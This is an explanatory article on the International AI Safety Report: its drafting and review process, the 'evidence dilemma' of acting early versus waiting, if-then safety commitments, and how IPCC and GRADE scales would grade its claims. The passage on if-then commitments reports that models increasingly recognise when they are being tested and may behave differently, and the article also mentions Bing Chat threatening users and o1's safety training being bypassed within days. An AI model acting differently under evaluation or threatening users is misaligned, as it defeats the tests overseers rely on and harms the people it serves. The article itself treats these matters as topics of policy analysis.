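# How the International AI Safety Report grades and communicates strength of evidence

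## What the Report is and how it is written

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. It reviews research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. The UK government commissioned the Report in 2023, and its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 (the 2025 Report) and February 2026 (the 2026 Report). Two shorter Key Updates came out between the two full editions.

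The Report covers risks ranging from AI-assisted scams, which have documented victims, to the possibility that people will lose control of AI systems. A minister or journalist reading the Report therefore needs to know how strong the evidence is for each claim. The answer depends partly on who wrote the claim and under what rules.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 Report

The series began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The mandate is in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit chair's statement of 2 November. Three months later, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out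 working principles. Their two objectives were to build a shared and current understanding of the safety of advanced AI and to do so by synthesising scientific literature. The UK government said it had taken inspiration from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the United Nations.

The interim version was ready for the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, about six months after the Report was commissioned. Its 75 contributors wrote that research on general-purpose AI "is not yet settled science" (Bengio, 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*). The 2025 Report, with 96 contributors, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris.

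Work on the report had stopped on 5 December 2024. In the weeks before publication, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, that were well above any in the finished text, and Bengio (2025) added a note about them at the front of *International AI Safety Report*. The Key Updates addressed this problem. Their writers argued that AI was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", as quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second appeared on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

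The 2026 Report, the latest full edition, came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. The series still has no permanent international home. The UK government agreed to supply the secretariat until the participating countries find one, according to its *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In 2026, the secretariat's staff still came from the UK AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

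### Who decides the wording

The team that wrote the 2026 Report, led by the Chair, "jointly had full discretion over its content" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The team has just over 30 members. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, oversee three chapter leads, four core writers and a larger writing group, whose members come mostly from universities, think tanks and research organisations such as Epoch AI and Apollo Research. The Chair has ultimate responsibility for the Report.

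The Report goes through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers and the Chair consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate", so they decide which changes to make.

Governments contribute to the Report through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country or organisation nominates one member. Some of the 2025 members were officials, including Canada's Chief Science Advisor and a member of the U.S. Department of Commerce. Others were professors, and Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, worked at Sony. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on membership, the panel advises the Chair on content, and its members also undertake to promote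 the findings at home. The 2026 Report describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only", which is slightly narrower than its role in the interim version, when, by Bengio's account, it also helped to shape the scope at the start. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). There were 30 nations in 2025, and only the United States is missing from the later list.

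The 24 Senior Advisers are prominent researchers who comment as individuals. In 2026 they included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Civil society reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND. Eighteen companies also commented on the draft, including makers of the systems the Report assesses, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

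The UK government claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 Report. This cannot be literally true, because the same page credits industry leaders with valuable input and says the writers included feedback where needed. The claim is more defensible if it means that no company or government had a veto. The UK government pays for the secretariat's support and owns the copyright, but Bengio wrote in both 2024 and 2025 that it mattered to him that the government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. Drafting rules also cannot remove the Report's dependence on companies that hold the data behind some claims. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies when they report growing use of AI in real cyberattacks.

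At the IPCC, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so the governments present have agreed to every sentence. Governments do not approve the International AI Safety Report this way, so they cannot use such a process to remove or soften a sentence, and none has endorsed any particular sentence.

Arrangements between these two are possible. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal for the design of a separate UN panel, would have let an advisory council amend a report's language, with a two-thirds vote on each change, to encourage political buy-in. Such a procedure gives a report more political weight but takes some control of the wording away from the scientists. The founders of the International AI Safety Report chose to keep that control with the scientists and accept less political weight.

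The 2026 Report has over 30 writers. A press release from the Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes it as "authored by" more than 100 independent experts, but that figure includes advisers and panel members who gave guidance. According to the Report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of any supporting government. The 2025 contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major". A sentence in the Report is therefore best read as what the writing team judged to be a fair account of the research after hearing objections, rather than as a statement that a hundred people endorsed.

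### Mandate and scope

The Report synthesises existing research and makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, follows the same rule because, according to Mila, recommendations could politicise the work and pull the panel away from the evidence. In public, Bengio also keeps his own policy views separate from the Report. When he told Transformer that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, he was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair of the Report.

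The rule does not make the Report neutral in every respect. Its subject is risk and risk management, and the 2025 Report states that it does not aim to assess all of AI's effects on society, including its benefits. A government could not weigh AI's harms against its benefits using the Report alone. The Report also makes occasional value judgements. The executive summary of the 2026 Report says that, for AI to reach its potential, "risks must be effectively managed". Few people would object, but this is partly a claim about what ought to be done, which no study could establish.

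The scope changed between the two full editions. The 2025 Report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 Report leaves these out and concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It also drops the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and adds one on human autonomy. Both editions cover scams, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control and effects on jobs.

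In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for narrowing the Report. Careful analysis is more valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and a narrower Report would complement other efforts, including the UN panel. According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, that panel has 40 members and a much broader remit, including human rights, healthcare, agriculture and the environment; it released a preliminary report in 2026 and expects to produce a fuller one in 2027.

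The writers removed bias and privacy from the 2026 Report on grounds of scope, so a reader comparing editions can't tell from their absence whether the evidence on them grew weaker. The writers chose to focus on the frontier, where the Chair says uncertainty is high. The word "emerging" can also mislead, because it covers both fraud with AI-generated content, which is already happening, and risks that may never materialise.

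### Evidence, agreement, likelihood and confidence

According to the executive summary of the 2026 Report, governments started the series so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk. A literature review most directly provides an account of what researchers have studied and how well. To get from that account to a risk's severity and likelihood, a reader has to distinguish four ideas.

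- **Strength of evidence** is how much, how good and how consistent the studies behind a claim are.
- **Agreement** is how far qualified experts accept the same claim.
- **Likelihood** is how probable an event or outcome is.
- **Confidence** is how sure the assessors are that a finding is right, given the evidence and the agreement.

A claim can rate differently on likelihood, agreement and evidence. Suppose an assessor has to judge whether an AI system will black out a whole country's power grid within five years. She asks 20 grid engineers, and 19 put the chance below 1 in 100. She then looks for studies and finds two computer simulations, both from one laboratory. The likelihood is low by the experts' estimate and agreement is high, but the evidence is limited.

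Her confidence in the finding "below 1 in 100" should be moderate at best. The 19 engineers know how grids work, so their judgment carries some weight. But they may all be relying on one untested assumption, for example that operators can always switch to manual control. If so, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 19 independent checks, because they would all be wrong if the assumption failed.

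Now suppose that six independent teams run realistic trials on different grids, and manual control holds every time. The engineers' estimate is still below 1 in 100 and the split is still 19 to 1, so likelihood and agreement haven't changed. But the evidence is much stronger, and the assessor can be much more confident.

Every team could instead find that an AI system can defeat the controls now in place. The evidence about today's grids would then be strong and consistent, but the engineers might still split evenly on the five-year forecast, because half expect operators to install better defences in time and half do not. More laboratory results would not settle this kind of disagreement, which is common in the field. Bengio and the other contributors to the interim version observed that differing views on large-scale risks often come from differing expectations about what society will do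 to limit them.

The most common mistake is to read "limited evidence" as "unlikely". In the first version of the example, the outcome was unlikely, but the engineers based that judgment on their general knowledge rather than on the two simulations. If they had put the chance at 1 in 3, the evidence would have been just as limited.

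## The evidence dilemma

Limited evidence does not make a risk unlikely, so governments sometimes have to decide how to respond before anyone knows how serious the risk is. If they act early, they may adopt a policy that does no good, but if they wait, the harm may come first. The Report calls this choice the "evidence dilemma", and Bengio and colleagues say their work aims to help policymakers navigate it.

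### How the wording has changed

Bengio described both parts of the evidence dilemma in May 2024, in his foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). He wrote that advanced AI was developing very rapidly and that there was "considerable uncertainty" about how it might affect people's lives. He gave this as the reason for a thorough review of the literature. The foreword did not present it as a choice between acting early and waiting, but the two full editions do, in several places and in slightly different words.

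| Passage | Risk of acting early | Risk of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 Report, key findings | "ineffective or unnecessary" measures | society "unprepared", or mitigation "impossible" |
| 2025 Report, executive summary | "unnecessary" measures | society "vulnerable to risks that emerge rapidly" |
| 2026 Report, executive summary | "entrenching ineffective interventions" | society "vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts" |
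| 2026 Report, introduction | "ineffective or even harmful interventions" | societies "vulnerable to potential risks" |
| 2026 Report, opening of the risk management chapter | none given | society "vulnerable" |
| 2026 Report, section on policy challenges | "ineffective or even harmful policies" | society "vulnerable to various risks" |

In these passages of the 2025 Report, Bengio's strongest criticism of early measures is that they may turn out to be useless. The 2026 wording adds that they may do damage, and the word "entrenching" implies that a bad policy can be hard to remove. It also drops the warning that waiting might make mitigation impossible. Both changes weaken the case for early action, so the later wording is more even-handed, except in the one passage that mentions only the downside of waiting.

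The explanation for the dilemma has also changed. In 2025 it was the pace and unpredictability of advances in AI. Bengio and colleagues still mention pace, but they also blame gaps in scientific understanding and companies knowing things about their systems that outsiders don't. This change is useful because a government can do little about unpredictable research but can require a company to disclose its test results.

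Both editions refer interchangeably to waiting for "stronger" evidence and waiting for "conclusive" evidence, but the two are quite different. Hardly anyone in AI policy wants to wait for conclusive evidence, and most disputes are about how much stronger the evidence should be before a government adopts a particular measure.

### Four premises

The dilemma rests on four claims:

1. AI capabilities change quickly.
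2. Evidence of harm arrives slowly.
3. Early measures may be ineffective or harmful.
4. Late measures may fail.

A government faces a dilemma only if evidence about a risk comes slowly and early measures against that same risk are expensive or unreliable. If evidence came quickly, the government could wait for it, and if early measures were cheap and reliable, it could adopt them without waiting.

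Recent results support the claim that AI capabilities change quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The claim is less secure as a forecast, because the same writers think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

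Fast progress in capabilities also doesn't always produce a fast-growing risk. Bengio's example of a risk that grew quickly is academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. But cheating takes little more than an internet connection. The 2025 Report acknowledges that building a biological weapon still requires substantial other resources and expertise, so cheating is a poor guide to how quickly that risk could grow.

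Evidence about AI's effects on society tends to come slowly, partly because tests before release are poor predictors of what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Studies of how AI companions affect people over several years must also run for that long.

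Some evidence arrives much faster. According to Bengio, users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release. A flaw in a model is easier to demonstrate than an effect on a population, so the premise that evidence arrives late is much stronger for slow social harms than for technical weaknesses.

The best example of early measures losing their effect is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which a threshold on training doesn't capture. Bengio and colleagues say this may make such thresholds less effective. An early rule could also do harm, for example by keeping a useful medical tool off the market, but showing that would take separate evidence.

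Major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve significantly from month to month. Late measures are most likely to fail when nobody can reverse the harm. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or close a criminal's account after a problem appears. Waiting is less dangerous then, although some people may be harmed before the company acts.

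The dilemma is therefore much harder for some risks than for others. Scams that use AI-generated content already have documented victims, so governments mainly need to find out which measures work. The dilemma is hardest for severe and irreversible harms that would produce little evidence before they happened.

### An illustration of the choice

A simple calculation shows how the premises interact. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the Report.

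Suppose a measure costs C, and the harm it targets is real with probability p and causes a loss of L if real. Acting now averts a share e of that loss, while acting after proof averts a smaller share d, because some of the damage has already happened. Suppose also that waiting always reveals whether the harm is real, so a government that waits never pays for a measure it doesn't need.

A government that acts now pays C in every case, and with probability p it also suffers the part of the harm that the measure fails to avert. Its expected cost is C + p(1 − e)L. A government that waits pays nothing if the harm isn't real. If the harm is real, the government pays C later and suffers a larger loss, so its expected cost is p(C + (1 − d)L). Acting now is cheaper when:

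p/(1 − p) > C/((e − d)L)

The left side is the odds that the harm is real, and the right side is the cost of the measure divided by the extra harm the government prevents by acting early rather than late.

Suppose the measure costs 1 and the harm costs 100. If acting now prevents 50% of the harm and acting later prevents 20%, the right side is 1/30, and acting now is better whenever the harm is more than about 3% likely. If acting now prevents only 22%, the right side is 1/2, and the threshold rises to about 33%.

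Now suppose two ministers agree that the probability of harm is 10% but disagree about the measure. With the measure that averts 50%, acting now has an expected cost of 6, compared with 8.1 for waiting. With the measure that averts 22%, acting now has an expected cost of 8.8, while the figure for waiting is still 8.1. The ministers could therefore reach opposite decisions even though they agree about the risk. In the formula, halving the advantage of acting early has the same effect as halving the odds that the harm is real.

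The probability of harm needed to justify acting now depends heavily on d. If the harm arrives so suddenly that late action averts nothing, d is zero, and even the measure that averts 22% is worth taking once the probability exceeds about 4%. If governments learn enough by waiting to design a much better measure, d could exceed e, and then no probability of harm would justify acting now.

The assumption that waiting reveals the truth also makes waiting look better than it is. If a real harm produces proof in time for late action in only half of cases, the threshold for the weaker measure falls from 33% to 8%. Secrecy and poor tests make timely proof less likely, so they strengthen the case for acting early even though they don't make the harm more likely to be real.

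Anyone applying this calculation to AI would need to know how well the measures work, but Bengio and colleagues write in the Report that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited. Policymakers therefore have limited evidence about both the harm and the remedy, though most descriptions of the dilemma emphasise only the harm.

### The case against a high bar for evidence

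*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high bar for evidence can make evidence harder to get, because governments postpone rules that would produce it. The paper criticizes the wider movement for "evidence-based AI policy" rather than the Report. Stephen Casper was a member of the writing group for both full editions of the Report.

They argue first that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but the model may still express subtler biases in the words and ideas it associates with the group. A good safety record can also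 be misleading when the failure would be sudden. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They compare quotations from those debates with recent statements about AI to show their similarity. I find this part of the argument weaker.

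The resemblance shows that people can misuse a call for evidence, but not that any particular call is insincere. The tobacco industry disputed harms that researchers had already documented, whereas the evidence for several frontier AI risks is thin.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a certain use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register a large model or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because these produce the missing information and usually cost less.

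They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and monitoring after release. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. They expect some companies to object to the burden, and reply that leading developers have already promised to do many of these things voluntarily. They answer the objection that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

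The illustration above supports much of this. With the weaker measure, a 10% probability of harm, and a 50% chance that proof arrives in time, the expected loss is 8.8 from acting now and about 9.1 from waiting, so the government should act. If a reporting rule ensured that proof always arrived in time, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 8.1, making it the better choice. The rule would be worth adopting if it added less than 0.7 to that loss, and it would also spare the government from acting on thin evidence. Casper and colleagues say the downside of a rule such as registration is "practically negligible", but they don't measure it. Fifteen such duties together could be a real burden for a small developer.

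### The fear of regulating on conjecture

Other critics, several of whom Casper and colleagues quote, worry that governments can use talk of a dilemma to justify regulating on guesswork. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence.

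Narayanan and Kapoor's point is a serious problem for any calculation like the one above. If nobody can estimate p, an advocate can still win the argument by assuming an enormous L. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 100, even the weaker measure is worth taking once the probability reaches about 0.5%. Few people could say confidently whether a speculative catastrophe is more or less likely than that, and the same reasoning would support many other measures.

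This is a good reason to distrust precise-looking numbers, but it doesn't make waiting the safe default. A government that declines to act because it can't estimate a probability is still assuming that the probability is low enough to justify inaction. The objection is stronger against expensive or irreversible measures than against cheap ones. The demand to consider marginal risk is also sound, and Bengio reports high-level agreement that this is how to judge the risks of more open AI models.

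The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. In a 2024 essay that Casper and colleagues criticise, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. That leaves room for less committal policy on weaker evidence. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since asked governments to generate evidence by encouraging tests before release, monitoring harms afterwards and requiring more public disclosure. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, who can lose their accounts or face legal action for testing whether they can bypass a model's safeguards.

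Some of their proposals would be worthwhile even if the AI risk never materialised. Better software security, for instance, protects against hackers whether or not they use AI. In the illustration's terms, such a measure has a very low net cost, so even a small probability of harm would justify it.

The remaining disagreement is about committal measures in the meantime, such as blocking a model's release. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in the writing groups of both full editions, and Narayanan was a Senior Adviser. Their involvement may help explain why the Report describes the dilemma without resolving it.

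### If-then commitments and early warning

A government or company can take a middle course between acting now and waiting for proof by deciding in advance what evidence will trigger what response. Bengio and colleagues call these plans "if-then commitments". They are a central part of the safety frameworks that 12 AI companies published or updated in 2025.

The developer first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm. It then names a capability that would make this possible, such as meaningfully helping novices to create and use biological weapons, and tests new models for it. If a model has that capability, the developer applies safeguards it specified beforehand, such as stronger security, limits on access and real-time monitoring. Many frameworks then call for an analysis of the remaining risk.

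A developer can set an alert below the level it considers dangerous, which gives it time to prepare before a model reaches that level. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that Bengio and colleagues describe includes such alert thresholds. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on such a plan. One person may expect AI to help novices build weapons within a year, while a sceptic expects that never to happen. Both can accept a safeguard that applies only if it does happen, and the sceptic expects the safeguard to impose almost no burden.

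They may still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Bengio distinguishes between frameworks that trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears and those that require developers to show evidence of safety before release. If tests are inconclusive, a developer can release the model under the first kind of framework but not under the second. Tests for poorly understood risks are often inconclusive, so the choice of framework may matter more than the exact threshold.

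Every such plan also depends on the tests. If a model behaves differently because it can tell that it is being tested, the tests may never show that the condition has been met, even when the capability exists. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise tests. They add that the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, that no standardised external audits exist, and that a study of earlier voluntary commitments found they were fulfilled unevenly. Companies can also revise their own frameworks, as several did in 2025. An if-then commitment is therefore more credible when someone other than the developer can check the condition and enforce the response.

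Some governments have begun to make parts of this compulsory. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, require developers to share certain information about risks. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to assess in detail how such requirements will affect actual risks.

### Is the framing neutral?

Bengio follows the Report's rule against policy recommendations and lets policymakers choose "the appropriate level of prudence and caution" when a risk remains ambiguous. The dilemma is compatible with this rule because a government could accept all four premises and still decide to regulate or to wait.

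The framing of the dilemma favors early action in some respects. In the 2025 wording, acting too early risks wasted effort, while waiting risks leaving society no longer able to protect itself, so early action sounds like the safer mistake. The 2026 wording largely corrects this. But neither wording mentions the benefits of AI that a premature rule might delay. For a patient waiting for a new treatment, that delay could be the main harm of acting early.

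The framing also takes the release of new AI systems as given, so only policymakers appear to be acting on limited evidence, even though a company that releases a model before anyone understands its effects is doing the same. Policymakers could equally ask how much evidence of safety a developer needs before release, and some of the frameworks Bengio describes take this approach. A government that starts from that question may reach a stricter policy from the same evidence.

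## How the Report compares with the scales used in climate science and medicine

Climate science and medicine have formal scales for grading the strength of evidence. The 2026 Report instead describes evidence in ordinary phrases, such as "early evidence suggests", and readers have to work out how much weight to give each one. Grading two of the Report's claims on both scales gives an idea of what a formal system would add and how much careful judges could still disagree.

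### The climate panel's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out rules for describing uncertainty consistently across the IPCC's three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to limit it.

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence here includes theory, models and expert judgment as well as observations. It is generally most robust when several independent lines of good evidence are consistent. Authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high.

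They use these two ratings to choose a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. No formula connects the nine possible pairs of ratings to the five levels. Confidence generally rises with evidence and agreement, but two teams could assign different levels to the same pair.

Authors don't always have to choose a level of confidence. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, they give either a level of confidence or a probability. When only one of these two ratings is at its highest, they do the same if possible, and otherwise report both ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues give no separate instruction for the three remaining pairs, such as medium evidence with medium agreement, although many findings about AI would probably receive one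 of them. They also reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for subjects of major concern, and ask authors to explain why they are presenting such a finding.

Confidence describes how sound a finding is, and authors should not treat it as a probability. For probabilities, the IPCC has a separate likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
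| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors with enough information should give a probability range instead of a word. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

The assessor who asked 20 engineers whether an AI system would black out a national power grid had limited evidence and high agreement. The engineers' estimate of less than 1 in 100 would count as "exceptionally unlikely", but the IPCC's rules call for high or very high confidence before assigning a probability to an event, and her confidence was moderate at best. She would do better to report "limited evidence, high agreement" and explain the engineers' reasoning, so that readers don't mistake their estimate for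 a tested result.

Throughout, authors should be only as precise as their knowledge allows. If a process is poorly understood, they give only the pair of ratings. If they know the direction of an effect but not its size, they can add a level of confidence. They give a likelihood when they can estimate a probability, and a full distribution only if a statistical analysis or a formal survey of experts supports one.

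Each key finding also needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors weighed the evidence and agreement. Because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest asking each author to write down a judgment before the discussion.

### The four levels used in medicine

Medical reviewers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Its users include the World Health Organization and Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of treatments. Reviewers first ask how a treatment compares with a specific alternative, for a given group of patients and a given outcome. They then rate how certain they are of the answer.

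High certainty means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means the true effect is probably close but could be substantially different. Low certainty means it may well be substantially different, and very low certainty means it probably is.

The starting level depends on the design of the studies. Randomised trials start at high, because chance decides who gets the treatment and the groups should otherwise be alike. Observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens, normally start at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons:

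- Risk of bias: the studies have flaws, such as many participants dropping out.
- Inconsistency: the studies find different effects and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the people, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: the studies are too small to pin the effect down.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished.

Reviewers lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one. They can also raise it for three reasons, which matter mainly for observational studies. The effect may be large, which usually means that it at least doubles or halves a risk. The effect may grow with the dose. Or the likely remaining biases may all work against the effect, so the true effect is probably at least as big as the one in the data. Reviewers seldom raise a rating they have already lowered.

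The link between smoking and lung cancer shows how observational evidence can receive a higher rating. The evidence starts at low because nobody has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking. But smokers develop lung cancer at more than ten times the rate of people who have never smoked, and the risk rises with the number of cigarettes, so reviewers can raise the rating to high.

GRADE has no separate rating for agreement among experts. Its "inconsistency" criterion covers whether the studies' results match, and agreement among a panel of doctors does not raise the score. GRADE also rates the strength of recommendations, which the Report would not need to do because it makes none.

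### Grading the employment claim

The 2026 Report states in its executive summary that, on early evidence, AI has not affected total employment. It also reports "some signs of declining demand" for early-career workers in certain occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. These two findings need separate grades.

Two well-known studies bear on them, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body that Bengio co-chairs, cites both. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used records from a large American payroll company to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with other workers, allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm at once. According to the UN panel's summary, employment in the exposed young group fell by roughly 15% relative to the others.

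The decline is relative, so it measures a gap between the groups and does not by itself show how many people lost work. If both groups started at 100 jobs and the comparison group grew to 120, a 15% relative decline would put the exposed group at 102, slightly more jobs than before.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found effects close to zero, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

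Both halves of the Report's claim can be true, because "no effect on overall employment" is compatible with a substantial effect on one group. For illustration, suppose young workers in exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers. A 15% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by 0.3%, which would be hard to notice among ordinary fluctuations.

On the IPCC's scale, a judge could rate the evidence for "no overall effect" as medium, because it comes from large administrative datasets, or as limited, because Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 occupations in one small country over a short period. The UN panel warns that the economic evidence is concentrated in the United States, Europe and large firms, and may not generalise to the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Agreement is easier to rate if the finding concerns only the past. Bengio and colleagues report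 that economists disagree about the size of future effects, but those economists can still accept the same figures for 2025. Medium confidence seems fair for a finding about a few rich countries up to 2025. For a finding about the whole world, an author would do better to write "limited evidence" and give no confidence level.

GRADE would rate the same finding lower. The studies are observational, so their evidence starts at low, and a reviewer who wanted an answer for all countries could lower it to very low for indirectness. The most common reason to raise a rating is a large effect, which cannot apply when the studies find almost no effect. Even a precise national study that found no effect would therefore be unlikely to rate above low, although a labour economist might reasonably trust it.

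The early-career finding leaves more room for disagreement. The main worry is confounding, that something other than AI caused the gap. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. A reviewer who thinks the comparison within firms doesn't adequately account for this would lower the rating from low to very low. Another might accept the comparison and note that the decline was concentrated where exposure to AI was highest, which resembles a dose–response pattern and could raise the rating to moderate. Two competent reviewers could therefore end up two levels apart. Neither could claim a large effect, because a 15% decline is far from a halving.

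They might also disagree about whether the Danish results contradict the American ones. The UN panel calls the difference evidence that the same technology can have different results in different institutional settings. This is possible, but two countries are too few to establish it. The researchers also made different comparisons, which may explain some of the difference. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared young workers across occupations, while Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. A judge can grade the studies separately unless he or she considers them comparable, in which case they have to count as inconsistent.

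The Report's word "demand" also doesn't quite match the evidence, because payroll records measure how many people have jobs rather than how many people employers want to hire. The two usually move together, but employment could also fall because fewer young people applied. Company announcements would be a worse guide to demand, since the UN panel cautions that some firms exaggerate AI's role when they explain layoffs.

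More payroll data of the same kind would not change the early-career ratings much. If another year of American records showed the gap widening from 15% to 20%, the gap would be harder to dismiss as a temporary dip, but the design would still be observational and the effect still far short of a halving. On the IPCC's scale, the new figures would add to the amount of evidence but not to the number of independent teams. The most useful next result would come from different researchers who used different data and could separate AI's effect from the other causes.

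### Grading the critical-thinking claim

Bengio and colleagues also write that, on early evidence, reliance on AI tools "can weaken critical thinking skills". Because of the word "can", the claim is true if reliance weakens the skills of some people in some circumstances, so a single good experiment could almost establish it. A policymaker would want to know how often this happens, to whom and by how much. The finding is close to being so general that it loses its substance, which Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to avoid.

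The UN panel's wording is narrower, saying that AI can undermine critical thinking when it substitutes for mental effort instead of supporting it. The panel cites a survey of 666 people, *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), which found that those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. A survey like this cannot show which came first. People who find critical thinking hard may be more inclined to use a chatbot for it.

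Three other studies in the UN panel's references come closer to showing a cause, though none of them tests critical thinking as such.

The largest randomised trial involved nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than students without AI. Those who used a version that gave hints and guided them through the steps improved by 127%. When the researchers took the tools away and tested everyone, students who had used the standard chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, according to Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The version with hints largely avoided this harm.

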